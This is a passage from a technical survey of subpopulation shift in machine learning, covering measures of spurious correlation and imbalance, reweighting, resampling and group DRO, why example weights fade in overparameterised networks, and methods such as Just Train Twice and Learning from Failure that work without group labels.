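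In attribute generalisation, some attribute values in the test data never occur in training. For these values, the attribute term is zero divided by zero, so the formula gives no prediction. Two of the benchmark's datasets are of this type. ImageNetBG tests familiar objects on unfamiliar backgrounds, and Living17, taken from BREEDS, tests on subclasses absent from training.

A third dataset, NICO++, has photographs of 60 classes in six contexts, such as grass and water. Yang and colleagues removed from training every pairing of class and context with fewer than 75 images. A context missing for one class may still appear with others. The attribute term for the missing pairing is then zero, and a classifier that matched the training data exactly would give that class zero probability in that context. This kind of shift is therefore as much an extreme spurious correlation as a separate kind.

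*A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift* (Wiles, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) gives an earlier framework with three kinds of shift, which treats unseen attribute values as a special case of rare ones. The remedies still differ, because resampling can repeat the few examples of a rare value but cannot produce examples of an unseen one. The framework also requires at least two values of the attribute in training, so that the model has some variation to learn from and can learn to ignore the attribute.

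### Measuring how much of each kind a dataset has

Yang and colleagues measure the correlation between attribute A and label Y by normalised mutual information, and imbalance by normalised entropy:

$$\text{NMI} = \frac{2\,I(A;Y)}{H(A)+H(Y)}, \qquad H_{\text{norm}}(Y) = \frac{H(Y)}{\log k}$$

Entropy H measures the uncertainty about a variable, mutual information I measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about the other, and k is the number of classes. A normalised mutual information (NMI) of 1 means perfect correlation, and a normalised entropy of 1 means perfect balance.

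In Waterbirds, 23.2 per cent of the training images show waterbirds, so H(Y) is 0.7817 bits. Water is the background in 25.9 per cent, so H(A) is 0.8249 bits. The entropy of the four groups together is 1.0683 bits. Hence

$$I(A;Y) = 0.7817 + 0.8249 - 1.0683 = 0.5383, \qquad \text{NMI} = \frac{2 \times 0.5383}{0.7817+0.8249} = 0.67$$

With two classes, log k is 1 bit, so the normalised label entropy is 0.78. Yang and colleagues list the mutual information as 0.37 because they use natural logarithms for it and base 2 for the entropies.

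Their values for ten datasets appear below. Among the datasets not yet introduced, MetaShift involves classifying images as cat or dog, with indoor or outdoor background as the attribute. CXRMultisite involves detecting pneumonia in X-rays from two hospitals, and MIMIC-CXR has the same task as CheXpert but uses data from another hospital. MIMICNotes involves predicting deaths from clinical notes, with gender as the attribute.

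| Dataset | NMI | Attribute entropy | Class entropy | Kinds assigned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.78 | Correlation, attribute imbalance, class imbalance |
| CXRMultisite | 0.13 | 0.51 | 0.12 | Correlation, attribute imbalance, class imbalance |
| CelebA | 0.11 | 0.98 | 0.61 | Correlation, class imbalance |
| MetaShift | 0.13 | 0.99 | 0.99 | Correlation |
| MultiNLI | 0.04 | 0.37 | 0.99 | Attribute imbalance |
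| CivilComments | 0.02 | 0.93 | 0.67 | Attribute imbalance, class imbalance |
| CheXpert | <0.001 | 0.85 | 0.47 | Attribute imbalance, class imbalance |
| MIMIC-CXR | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.97 | Attribute imbalance |
| MIMICNotes | <0.0001 | 0.99 | 0.45 | Class imbalance |
| NICO++ | 0.04 | 0.96 | 0.98 | Attribute imbalance, class imbalance, attribute generalisation |

Six of the benchmark's twelve datasets have more than one kind of shift. The assignments don't follow a fixed threshold. An entropy of 0.98 counts as imbalance for the classes in NICO++ but not for the attributes in CelebA. MultiNLI is not marked as having a spurious correlation, although Yang and colleagues describe negation words as highly correlated with contradiction. Its Cramér's V, another measure of association they report, is close to CelebA's (0.25 against 0.31).

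NMI also depends heavily on class balance. CXRMultisite draws 90 per cent of its pneumonia patients from one hospital and 90 per cent of its healthy patients from the other, nearly as strong a link as the 95 per cent in Waterbirds. Its NMI is only 0.13 because fewer than 2 per cent of the patients have pneumonia. With equal numbers of sick and healthy patients, the same 90 per cent split would give an NMI of 0.53.

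*OOD-Chameleon* (2024) uses a simpler measure, the share of training examples whose attribute and label agree, which is 95 per cent for Waterbirds and about 90 per cent for CXRMultisite. This measure has the opposite flaw, because it can be high even when the attribute and label are unrelated. If 98 per cent of patients are healthy and 98 per cent come from one hospital, agreement is 96 per cent even when hospital and health are unrelated. Neither measure captures how easily a model can read the attribute from the input, which Hermann and colleagues found also affects how much the model relies on it.

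### Where the kinds run together

Waterbirds counts as having an imbalance of backgrounds, but this is a by-product of its class imbalance and its spurious correlation. If 23 per cent of the birds are waterbirds and 95 per cent of each kind are on the matching background, about 26 per cent of the pictures must show water. Kim and colleagues prove a more general link between imbalance and spurious correlation. Suppose a binary attribute always agrees with the label in one subpopulation and never does in another, and labels are balanced in both. If the first subpopulation makes up a share ρ of the mixture, the correlation between attribute and label is 2ρ − 1, so the spurious correlation is equivalent to the imbalance between the two subpopulations.

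Class imbalance can also create correlations by chance. *Imbalanced Classification through the Lens of Spurious Correlations* (2025) considers an irrelevant feature that is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The chance that it has the same value in all n examples of a rare class is 2^(1−n), or 1 in 16 for five examples. Among 1,000 such features, about 62 would have the same value in all five examples. More examples of the common class help expose these coincidences, but with diminishing returns.

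Experiments disagree on how much the kind of shift matters. *ODP-Bench* (2025) tested algorithms that estimate a model's accuracy on new data without labels. The algorithms failed when the groups involved a strong spurious correlation. When the groups were the seven categories of an image collection, the average rank correlation for each category was between 0.64 and 0.79. The datasets differed as well as the kind of group, so the comparison is only suggestive.

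In *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025) controlled this better by resampling images with several labelled attributes to impose correlations, rare values and unseen values, alone or together. They evaluated 26 algorithms and more than 100,000 models. Combined shifts were usually harder than single ones, although one hard shift tended to dominate. A method that helped with one kind of shift also tended to help with the others, whereas Yang and colleagues found gains only for some kinds. The choice of methods may explain part of this difference. Many methods in Yang and colleagues' benchmark rebalance groups or classes, while the best methods in Jeon and colleagues' study were simple image augmentations, which alter many attributes at once.

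The formula rests on two doubtful assumptions. To handle several attributes, Yang and colleagues assume that they are independent and multiply one attribute term for each. Suppose that a bird is too blurred to identify and that every water background also contains visible waves. The water alone raises the probability of "waterbird" from 23 to 85 per cent, a factor of 3.67. Counting the waves as a second, independent attribute multiplies it by 3.67 again, which gives an impossible probability above 3. This problem doesn't arise in the benchmark, which uses a single attribute per dataset. Tang and colleagues explicitly avoid the independence assumption.

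The other assumption is that core features are cleanly distinct from attributes. Tang and colleagues do not assume that a model can separate the two, because classification would then require only simple feature selection. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction is hard even to define in Living17. A Dalmatian differs from a poodle in its body as well as its surroundings, so the core-feature term, which is supposed to be stable, changes too.

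### When the relation between input and label changes

Tabular data pose a more basic problem, because P(y | x) itself can change between populations. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, compared populations in US census and traffic data, such as residents of different states. In 169 pairs, accuracy fell by more than 8 percentage points from one population to the other. They estimated that a change in P(y | x) accounted for over half of the drop in 87 per cent of those pairs. They expect such changes to be less common in images and text, where the input usually contains most of what a person needs to assign the label.

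One of Liu and colleagues' tasks is to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000. A model trained on data from California was 10.3 points less accurate in Puerto Rico, and the relation between input and income differed most for college-educated people in fields such as management and education. Reweighting groups defined by income bracket and sex multiplies the odds of a high income by one factor for all women and another for all men, whatever their education or job, so it cannot reproduce a change concentrated in certain occupations. In their experiments, balancing methods built on XGBoost, a standard ensemble of decision trees, did about as well as XGBoost alone.

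Much of the drop in Puerto Rico was due to a missing variable, each person's English proficiency. When Liu and colleagues added it to the data, the drop shrank to 2.1 points. Adding it did not significantly improve results in South Dakota, so which variable is useful to add depends on where the model will be used.

*When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal et al., 2025) gives a reason why an added column can help. When the distribution of a hidden common cause U changes, P(x), P(y) and P(y | x) can all change together, while the joint distribution of x and y for each value of U stays fixed. This is subpopulation shift in the strict sense, with the values of U as groups, although the groups are unrecorded. In a simulation from the paper, y rose with x within every environment, but a regression on the pooled data predicted that y falls as x rises. Group DRO, which trains to reduce the highest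 group loss, made a similar error. Adding a variable that carried information about U improved predictions in new environments.

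## Giving rare groups more weight: resampling, reweighting and group DRO

Anyone who knows the group of every training example can change how much each group counts in training. If each example in group g gets the weight $\beta_g/\alpha_g$, the group's share at test time divided by its share in training, the weighted training risk equals the test risk:

$$\sum_g \alpha_g \cdot \frac{\beta_g}{\alpha_g}\, R_g(f) = \sum_g \beta_g R_g(f)$$

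Importance weighting multiplies each group's loss by the ratio of its future share of the data to its training share. It is exact if only the group proportions change. Since the future shares are usually unknown, most balancing methods aim for equal shares, which may not be the best target. Group DRO has no fixed target and moves weight during training towards whichever groups have the highest loss.

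### The algorithms

Loss reweighting multiplies each example's loss by a number inversely proportional to the size of its group. With m groups, and $n_g$ of the n training examples in group g, the objective is

$$\hat R_{\text{rw}}(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{n}{m\,n_{g_i}}\, \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

On Waterbirds, the weight is 21.4 for a waterbird on land and 0.34 for a landbird on land, so one waterbird on land counts as much as 62 landbirds on land.

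Oversampling changes how often each example appears without changing the loss. Each draw picks one of the m groups uniformly at random, then a random example from that group, so example i has probability $1/(m\,n_{g_i})$ of being drawn. In one epoch (as many draws as there are training examples), each waterbird on land appears about 21 times, while each landbird on land appears about once every three epochs.

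Subsampling cuts every group to the size $n_{\min}$ of the smallest. It chooses a random subset S once, before training, and then minimises the ordinary average loss over it:

$$\hat R_{\text{sub}}(\theta) = \frac{1}{m\,n_{\min}} \sum_{i \in S} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

This leaves 224 of the 4,795 images in Waterbirds and 5,548 of the 162,770 in CelebA.

The names of these methods vary between papers. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) uses "reweighting" for what others call oversampling or upsampling. All three methods can also balance classes instead of groups, which requires no attribute labels.

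Group DRO minimises the largest group loss, $\max_g \hat R_g(\theta)$. It keeps a weight $q_g$ for each group, with the weights summing to one, and alternates between two updates. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, write the first as

$$q_g \leftarrow \frac{q_g \exp\!\big(\eta_q \hat R_g(\theta)\big)}{\sum_h q_h \exp\!\big(\eta_q \hat R_h(\theta)\big)}$$

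and a gradient step on the weighted loss follows:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta_\theta \sum_g q_g \nabla \hat R_g(\theta)$$

The step sizes $\eta_q$ and $\eta_\theta$ control how fast the group weights and the model change. In practice, the algorithm estimates the losses from small batches. Sagawa and colleagues found that an earlier version, which used only the group with the worst average loss at each step, was unstable. Their gradual update takes less than 5 per cent more time than ordinary training. They prove that it converges when the loss is convex, but neural networks have non-convex losses.

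### One group DRO update

Suppose a bird classifier's score includes the background, coded as 1 for water and −1 for land, multiplied by a weight. The losses below are invented, and every example in a group has the same loss. Under cross-entropy, each group's gradient for the background weight then has size $1 - e^{-\text{loss}}$. The gradient is negative for bias-aligned groups, whose loss falls as the background weight rises, and positive for bias-conflicting groups. All four groups start with a group weight of 0.25, and $\eta_q$ is 0.1.

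| Group | Loss | Group weight after the update | Gradient for the background weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 0.05 | 0.240 | −0.05 |
| Landbird on water | 0.40 | 0.248 | 0.33 |
| Waterbird on land | 1.20 | 0.269 | 0.70 |
| Waterbird on water | 0.20 | 0.243 | −0.18 |

The group weight for waterbirds on land is 0.25 × exp(0.12) = 0.282 divided by the total for all groups, 1.048, which gives about 0.269. The weighted sum of the gradients is 0.21, so a gradient step with a learning rate of 0.1 lowers the background weight by 0.021. ERM weights the same gradients by each group's share of the training data, which gives a sum of −0.055, so the step raises the background weight by about 0.006.

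A single update barely changes the group weights, and equal weights alone would have given a gradient of 0.20. The effect of the exponential compounds over many updates. If the losses stayed the same for 50 updates, waterbirds on land would have 97 per cent of the weight. Normally their loss would fall well before then, and other groups would regain weight.

This feedback is the main difference between group DRO and loss reweighting, which uses fixed weights based on the number of examples in each group. A small group that is easy to classify gets a large weight under reweighting but not under group DRO. If the loss is convex, some fixed set of weights makes the group DRO solution optimal, although finding those weights is as hard as solving the original problem. If the loss is not convex, there may be no such weights. Sagawa and colleagues construct a case with two data points in which group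 DRO reaches a worst loss of 0.6, while every fixed weighting gives a worst loss of 1.0.

### Equal in expectation, different in practice

For a fixed model, reweighting, oversampling and subsampling all have the same expected loss, which is the plain average of the m group losses. Reweighting gives each group 1/m of the total weight, and oversampling gives it 1/m of the draws. Subsampling keeps an equally large random subset of each group, and that subset has the same expected loss as the whole group.

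Training departs from this average because it takes many small steps on limited data. When Waterbirds is trained with loss reweighting and random batches of 32 images, about 69 per cent of the batches contain no waterbird on land. When one does appear, its gradient has 21 times the usual weight. Oversampling puts an average of eight in every batch, which makes the updates steadier, but they are all drawn from the same 56 images.

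Subsampling drops some examples, so the model no longer has to fit them. The other two methods keep every example and change only how much each one influences training. This difference determines the outcome when a model can fit the whole training set.

### How a network can ignore the weights

If a model cannot fit all its training data, the weights determine which mistakes it makes. A straight line fitted to a curve, for example, follows the curve most closely where the weights are largest. A large network can fit every example, so it faces no such trade-off. Byrd and Lipton (2018) examined what weights do in such networks in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*

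One experiment trained a network to tell cats from dogs in 10,000 small photographs, with relative class weights from 256:1 to 1:256. The weights strongly affected early predictions, but after 1,000 epochs they had no clear relation to the fraction of test images classified as dogs. The same happened with BERT, a pretrained language model, but only after more than 100 epochs, and users typically fine-tune it for three or four. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), a small replication, reached consistent conclusions.

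Logistic regression on separable data shows why the effect fades. For a large margin z, the cross-entropy loss is close to $e^{-z}$. Multiplying it by a weight w gives

$$w\,e^{-z} = e^{-(z - \ln w)}$$

so a weight has the same effect as subtracting ln(w) from the example's margin. For a weight of 62, that is 4.1. But on separable data a model can always reduce the loss further by scaling up all its parameters, so the margins grow without limit. A shift of 4.1 matters a great deal when margins are around 5 and hardly at all when they are around 500. Gradient descent therefore approaches the same max-margin classifier with or without the weights. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (2021) finds that on separable data the weights affect the speed of convergence.

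Zhai and colleagues extend the argument to weights that change during training, such as those in group DRO. Their simplest case is a linear model with squared loss and more parameters than examples. The gradient of each example's loss is a multiple of its input vector, so training can only move the parameters by a linear combination of the input vectors, whatever the weights. If those vectors are linearly independent, exactly one such combination fits all the labels, so every weighting that reaches zero training loss from the same start ends at the same model. In a demonstration with five images of the digit 0 and one of the digit 1, ERM, importance weighting and group DRO all converged to the same parameters.

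They prove a similar result for very wide neural networks if the learning rate is small and the weights settle at positive values. Ordinary networks have finite width and train for a limited time, so they may not reach the limit the theorem describes. In Sagawa and colleagues' 2019 experiments, group DRO without extra regularisation did no better than ERM on the worst group in CelebA but about 17 points better on Waterbirds, even though both models fitted all their training data.

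Reaching the same solution as ERM is a problem because that solution often doesn't use the core features. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) explain why in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*. A model that relies on a clean spurious feature has to memorise only the minority examples, while one that relies on a noisy core feature has to memorise hard cases from every group. This argument is similar to the geometric skew argument of Nagarajan and colleagues.

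One set of experiments varied the size of the model while reweighting the loss. On CelebA, the smallest network misclassified 25.6 per cent of the worst group in the test set, while networks large enough to fit all the training data misclassified more than 60 per cent. On synthetic data, increasing the model's size no longer raised the worst-group error once the minority groups were as large as the majority groups.

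### What restores the effect

In their 2019 experiments on group DRO, Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on the image datasets and BERT on MultiNLI, and tested two ways of keeping the networks from fitting their training data perfectly. An L2 penalty adds the squared size of the parameters to the loss, which stops margins from growing indefinitely. Early stopping ends training before margins have grown far. Worst-group test accuracies, in per cent, were as follows.

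| Training | Waterbirds, ERM | Waterbirds, group DRO | CelebA, ERM | CelebA, group DRO | MultiNLI, ERM | MultiNLI, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 60.0 | 76.9 | 41.1 | 41.1 | 65.7 | 66.4 |
| Strong L2 penalty | 21.3 | 84.6 | 37.8 | 86.7 | – | – |
| Early stopping | 6.7 | 86.0 | 25.0 | 88.3 | 66.0 | 77.7 |

Regularisation alone lowered ERM's worst-group accuracy on the image datasets. When a model can no longer fit all the training data, ERM fits the rare groups poorly. With the strong penalty on Waterbirds, ERM's worst-group accuracy was only 35.7 per cent even on the training data, against 97.5 per cent for group DRO.

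The penalties were 10,000 times the usual strength on Waterbirds and 1,000 times on CelebA. This agrees with Zhai and colleagues' finding that a penalty too weak to noticeably reduce training performance leaves the model close to the one ERM produces. On MultiNLI, a strong penalty didn't help, but early stopping did. Byrd and Lipton found that an L2 penalty restored some of the effect of example weights, but dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, did not. This fits the margin explanation, because dropout does not penalise large parameters. They also object that the regularisation strength determines how much the example weights matter, and nobody has a principled way to choose it. In practice, researchers try several settings and compare worst-group accuracy on validation data.

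Even with strong regularisation, models generalise worse on small groups. On Waterbirds, group DRO's accuracy on the smallest group fell by 15.4 points from training to test, compared with 1.0 point on the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss before taking the maximum. With C = 2, this adds 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6 to 90.5 per cent, while average accuracy fell from 96.6 to 93.7. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose by only 1.1 points.

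Discarding majority data improves worst-group performance even when the network still fits its training data perfectly. With fewer majority examples, a network that relies on core features has fewer hard cases to memorise, so core features require less memorisation relative to the spurious one. In the 2020 experiments on CelebA, a large network trained on a balanced 3.4 per cent of the data had a worst-group error of 15.1 per cent. The best reweighted network, a small one trained on all the data, had a worst-group error of 25.6 per cent. Their average errors were almost equal, at 11.1 and 11.3 per cent. Larger models had lower worst-group error after subsampling but higher worst-group error with reweighting.

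In *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?*, Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues (2022) offer a theory of when discarding data helps. In one dimension, the max-margin boundary lies halfway between the largest example of the lower class and the smallest example of the upper class. Suppose both classes are Gaussian with standard deviation 1, the majority centred on −4 with 10,000 examples and the minority on 4 with 100. The most extreme of 10,000 draws lies on average 3.85 from the centre, and the most extreme of 100 lies 2.51 away. The boundary is therefore at about 0.67 instead of 0. A boundary at 0.67 misclassifies 0.04 per cent of the minority class, compared with 0.003 per cent for a boundary at 0. Cutting the majority to 100 examples moves the boundary back to 0 on average, though it will vary more from sample to sample.

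The benefit disappears if the classes have hard edges, as uniform distributions do. Both samples then nearly reach the edge, so extra majority examples don't move the boundary. Chaudhuri and colleagues prove corresponding results for balanced classes with unequal groups, where the imbalance tilts the boundary instead of shifting it. Their theory covers linear max-margin classifiers trained on separable data, so it doesn't show that subsampling is better for a model whose training stops early or that can't fit the data. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026), a library for testing models when the sources of the data change, still cites this explanation to justify discarding data.

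### Simple balancing against more complex methods

By 2021, researchers had proposed many specialised methods to improve worst-group accuracy. Idrissi and colleagues compared some of them with simple balancing on four datasets. For each method and dataset, they tried 50 random combinations of hyperparameters, ran each five times, and chose the combination and stopping point with the best worst-group accuracy on validation data. The worst-group test accuracies, in per cent, were as follows.

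| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 79.7 | 85.5 | 67.6 | 61.3 | 73.5 |
| Class-balanced oversampling | 82.9 | 86.1 | 68.0 | 67.5 | 76.2 |
| Class-balanced subsampling | 79.9 | 82.4 | 64.9 | 51.2 | 69.6 |
| Group-balanced oversampling | 84.3 | 87.6 | 69.6 | 72.0 | 78.4 |
| Group-balanced subsampling | 85.6 | 89.1 | 68.9 | 71.8 | 78.8 |
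| Group DRO | 86.9 | 87.1 | 78.0 | 69.9 | 80.5 |

Group DRO's lead comes entirely from MultiNLI. Without that dataset, group-balanced subsampling averages 82.2 per cent, while group DRO and group-balanced oversampling both average 81.3. Just Train Twice, a more complex method that trains without group labels, averaged 74.1 per cent over all four datasets, less than class-balanced oversampling. Subsampling was also much faster than group DRO, with a median of 5 minutes per epoch compared with 39.

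MultiNLI's three classes are almost equal in size, so class-balanced subsampling removes only 309 of its 206,175 training examples. It is practically the same method as ERM on this dataset, yet it scored 2.7 points lower in the table. Other differences of two or three points in the table could therefore also be due to random variation and tuning. Tuning probably also explains much of why ERM scored nearly twice as high on CelebA in this table as in the 2019 experiments with standard training.

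Group DRO's advantage on MultiNLI is too large for that explanation, and it also appears in the 2019 work, where group DRO reached 77.7 per cent, against 66.4 for ERM and 64.8 for oversampling. All three used the same grid of L2 penalties and the best stopping point. Idrissi and colleagues conjecture that full balancing is too drastic for a correlation that affects few examples. About 7 per cent of the sentence pairs contain one of the negation words, but cutting all six groups to the size of the smallest leaves only 4.4 per cent of the data. Group DRO can give the rare groups extra weight without forcing negation and label to be independent.

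Idrissi and colleagues also tested how much each method depended on regularisation by ruling out early stopping and strong L2 penalties. Average worst-group accuracy fell by 12 points for group-balanced oversampling and 10.3 for group DRO, but by only 1.5 for group-balanced subsampling, as the interpolation argument predicts. They therefore recommend trying subsampling first.

They add that oversampling with early stopping is a kind of subsampling. Their best oversampled model on Waterbirds stopped after three epochs, or about 3,600 draws from each group. Some of those draws repeat the same landbirds on land, so the model would have seen about 64 per cent of the images in that group. It would have seen each waterbird on land about 64 times.

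### Collapse late in training and the cost of discarding data

LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, tested class balancing, rather than group balancing, without careful tuning. They fine-tuned pretrained networks with standard hyperparameters until the training loss was almost zero. On CelebA and CivilComments, worst-group accuracy collapsed during training whether they oversampled or reweighted the loss, and ended no higher than without balancing. Idrissi and colleagues had obtained good results on the same datasets, but they used group labels to choose hyperparameters and a stopping point. LaBonte and colleagues agree that well-tuned early stopping seems to reduce the problem.

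*Group Robustness Under the Microscope* (Zhang, 2025), a thesis by one of the co-authors, reports the same collapse when the groups themselves are balanced. It occurred on CelebA and CivilComments with both methods, and on MultiNLI with loss reweighting, so perfect group labels don't prevent it.

LaBonte and colleagues attribute the collapse to overfitting on the rarest group in the smaller class. Group-balanced oversampling on CelebA draws each of the 1,387 blond men about 29 times per epoch, so a long run repeats each image many hundreds of times. According to the interpolation argument, the weights instead lose their influence and the model returns to what ERM would have learned. The observed decline is compatible with both explanations. Accuracy clearly below ERM's would point to overfitting on repeated images, because fading weights alone should lower accuracy only to ERM's level.

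Whether discarding data avoids the problem depends on which examples it removes. Balancing the classes on CelebA by subsampling keeps every blond man and raises their share of the data from 0.9 to 2.9 per cent. It was the best class-balancing method on CelebA in LaBonte and colleagues' experiments. On Waterbirds, the larger class is landbirds, and only 184 of them are on water. Cutting landbirds to the number of waterbirds leaves only about 56 landbirds on water, and worst-group accuracy fell. Group-balanced subsampling also leaves 56 landbirds on water, but it cuts both majority groups to 56 as well, and it had the highest score on Waterbirds in Idrissi and colleagues' comparison.

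An intermediate method, which LaBonte and colleagues call mixture balancing, discards some of the larger class and then oversamples the smaller one to make up the difference. On Waterbirds, keeping twice as many landbirds as waterbirds gave a worst-group accuracy of 81.1 per cent, against 79.9 for oversampling alone. On CivilComments, a ratio of 3 to 1 was best, but on CelebA full subsampling did better, with 74.1 per cent. Keeping all the data and sampling the classes at a ratio of 2 to 1 worked less well, probably because it corrects only part of the imbalance.

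The choice of balancing method also affects whether larger models help. LaBonte and colleagues found that when the class balancing suited the dataset, larger pretrained models had higher worst-group accuracy, by up to 12 points among models that fitted all their training data. Without balancing, or with an unsuitable method, larger models did no better or did worse. The harm from size in the 2020 experiments, which disappeared after subsampling, is therefore not a general property of large models.

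### The cost in average accuracy

Weighting groups equally usually lowers average accuracy when the test data have the original mix of groups. In the 2019 experiments with tuned regularisation, average accuracy on Waterbirds was 97.0 per cent for ERM, 95.1 for oversampling and 93.5 for group DRO. On CelebA, it was 94.9 per cent for ERM and 92.9 for both alternatives. Some loss is unavoidable when the nuisance attribute carries real information about the label, as in the Gaussian model described earlier. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a similar trade-off for regression, where relying to some extent on the spurious feature can reduce test loss on data from the training distribution.

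Shen and Zhao (2025), in *Boosting Test Performance with Importance Sampling*, trace the lower average to a mismatch between the training objective and the test data. They assume that the test data has the same class proportions as the training data, but that every attribute value is equally common within each class. If the attribute is known, importance weighting divides the attribute value's share of its class in the test data by its share in the training data. A waterbird on land gets a weight of 0.5/0.050, or about 9.9, and a landbird on water gets about 10.0. If all groups had equal shares instead, the weights would be 21.4 and 6.5.

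The Waterbirds test set fits Shen and Zhao's assumption almost exactly, so group balancing gives waterbirds more weight than is best for average accuracy on that test set. The extra weight may still be worthwhile if the aim is worst-group accuracy and waterbirds on land remain the hardest group.

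## Training and model selection without group labels

Group balancing and group DRO require the attribute to be labeled for every training example. For CivilComments, someone would have to check 148,304 comments for mentions of eight identities. Labeling is also impossible when nobody has noticed the shortcut. Researchers have therefore developed ways to guess which training examples are bias-conflicting, usually from the mistakes of a first model. Most researchers have still used group labels on validation data to choose the settings of these methods.

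### Just Train Twice

In *Just Train Twice*, Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) train a network by ERM for a limited number of epochs and collect the training examples it misclassifies, which they call the error set E. They then train a second network on all the data, counting each error λ times:

$$J(\theta) = \lambda \sum_{i \in E} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i) + \sum_{i \notin E} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

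If λ is 1, this is ordinary ERM. The reasoning is that a briefly trained network has learned to use the background but not yet the bird's own features, so it misclassifies birds on backgrounds unusual for their class.

On Waterbirds, the error set contained 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land. Its full make-up can be calculated from the ratios Liu and colleagues report for each group. The last column shows the resulting training mix for λ = 50, a value chosen here for illustration.

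| Group | Share of training set | Share of error set | Share when errors count 50 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 73% | 1% | 21% |
| Landbird on water | 4% | 27% | 20% |
| Waterbird on land | 1% | 19% | 14% |
| Waterbird on water | 22% | 53% | 44% |

More than half of the error set is bias-aligned. Liu and colleagues suspect that the first network misclassifies many waterbirds on water because waterbirds are rare overall. Removing these images from the error set lowered worst-group accuracy from 86.7 to 80.7 per cent. Replacing every image in the error set with a random one from the same group lowered it by only 0.7 points. The method therefore seems to work by roughly balancing groups and classes rather than by finding particular images. This may partly explain why plain class balancing did slightly better than Just Train Twice in Idrissi and colleagues' comparison.

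The first network has to stop training at the right time. On Waterbirds, results were good when it trained for 40 to 60 epochs and worse outside that range. With too little training it makes mistakes of every kind, and with too much it memorises the rare examples, which leaves few errors to collect.

### Learning from Failure

Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Failure*, train two networks at the same time on the same batches. They want the first to rely on the shortcut as heavily as possible, so they replace cross-entropy with a generalised version:

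$$\text{GCE} = \frac{1 - p^q}{q}$$

Here p is the probability the network assigns to the correct label, and q is a setting between 0 and 1. The gradient of this loss is the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by $p^q$. At q = 0.7, that factor is 0.93 for an example with p = 0.9 and 0.20 for one with p = 0.1. The loss therefore gives more relative weight than cross-entropy does to examples the network already gets right, which reinforces whatever it learned first.

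The second network uses ordinary cross-entropy (CE), with a weight on each example that compares the losses of the biased network B and the second network D:

$$W(x) = \frac{\text{CE}_B(x)}{\text{CE}_B(x) + \text{CE}_D(x)}$$

For example, a bias-aligned image with a loss of 0.05 in the biased network and 0.5 in the other gets a weight of 0.09. A bias-conflicting image with losses of 3 and 0.7 gets a weight of 0.81.

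Exaggerating the first network's bias is essential. On a version of Colored MNIST in which 99 per cent of the training images were bias-aligned, the second network reached 74.0 per cent accuracy on test images with no correlation between colour and digit. When Nam and colleagues trained the first network with ordinary cross-entropy instead, the second reached only 49.9 per cent, compared with 50.3 per cent for ERM. A network trained with ordinary cross-entropy partly learns the digits as well as the colours, so its losses identify bias-conflicting images less reliably.

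### CVaR DRO and inferred environments

CVaR DRO needs no separate first model. CVaR stands for conditional value at risk, which here means the average loss on the fraction α of training examples with the highest loss. As an optimisation problem, it is

$$\max_{w}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i) \quad \text{with} \quad 0 \le w_i \le \frac{1}{\alpha n},\ \ \sum_i w_i = 1$$

One approach is to minimise the average loss over the fraction α of the training data with the highest losses. No subset of at least that size can have a higher average loss, so lowering it protects every group that large, whatever attribute defines the group. But it also protects subsets that nobody would call a group, such as the blurriest photographs. In Liu and colleagues' experiments on CelebA, this method with the best α selected 1,387 images, the same as the number of blond men, but only 13 per cent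 of the blond men were among them. Just Train Twice gave extra weight to nearly 95 per cent of the blond men, using a much larger set of images.

The selected examples also change during training, because extra weight lowers their loss and other examples replace them. Liu and colleagues tested the effect of this by recomputing the error set of Just Train Twice as the second network trained. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 77.1 per cent when they updated the set every 10 epochs and 88.6 per cent when they updated it every 50.

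Another approach uses a reference model's predictions to divide the training data into groups. The best-known method, environment inference for invariant learning (EIIL), splits the data into two environments so that the relation between the reference model's predictions and the true labels differs as much as possible between them. If the reference model relies on the background, one environment contains mostly bias-aligned examples and the other mostly bias-conflicting ones. The user then trains a new model on both environments, either with group DRO or with a penalty on features whose relation to the label differs between them.

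### When early errors do not mark the rare groups

All these methods treat a high loss as a sign that an example belongs to a rare group. Just Train Twice, Learning from Failure and EIIL also need a first model that relies mainly on the shortcut, which usually means that the network has to learn the shortcut before the core features. Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, derive a condition for this in a simplified model of a very wide network, in which separate parts learn the two kinds of feature. Let $s_c$ and $s_n$ be the strengths of the core and nuisance features, and p the fraction of bias-aligned examples. At the start of training, an example's expected margin grows at the rate

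$$\frac{s_c \pm s_n(2p-1)}{2}$$

with a plus sign for bias-aligned examples and a minus sign for bias-conflicting ones. If $s_n(2p-1)$ exceeds $s_c$, the expected margin of every bias-conflicting example is negative for a while, so the network tends to misclassify it. At p = 0.95, the nuisance feature has to be only 1.11 times as strong as the core feature. At p = 0.6, it has to be five times as strong.

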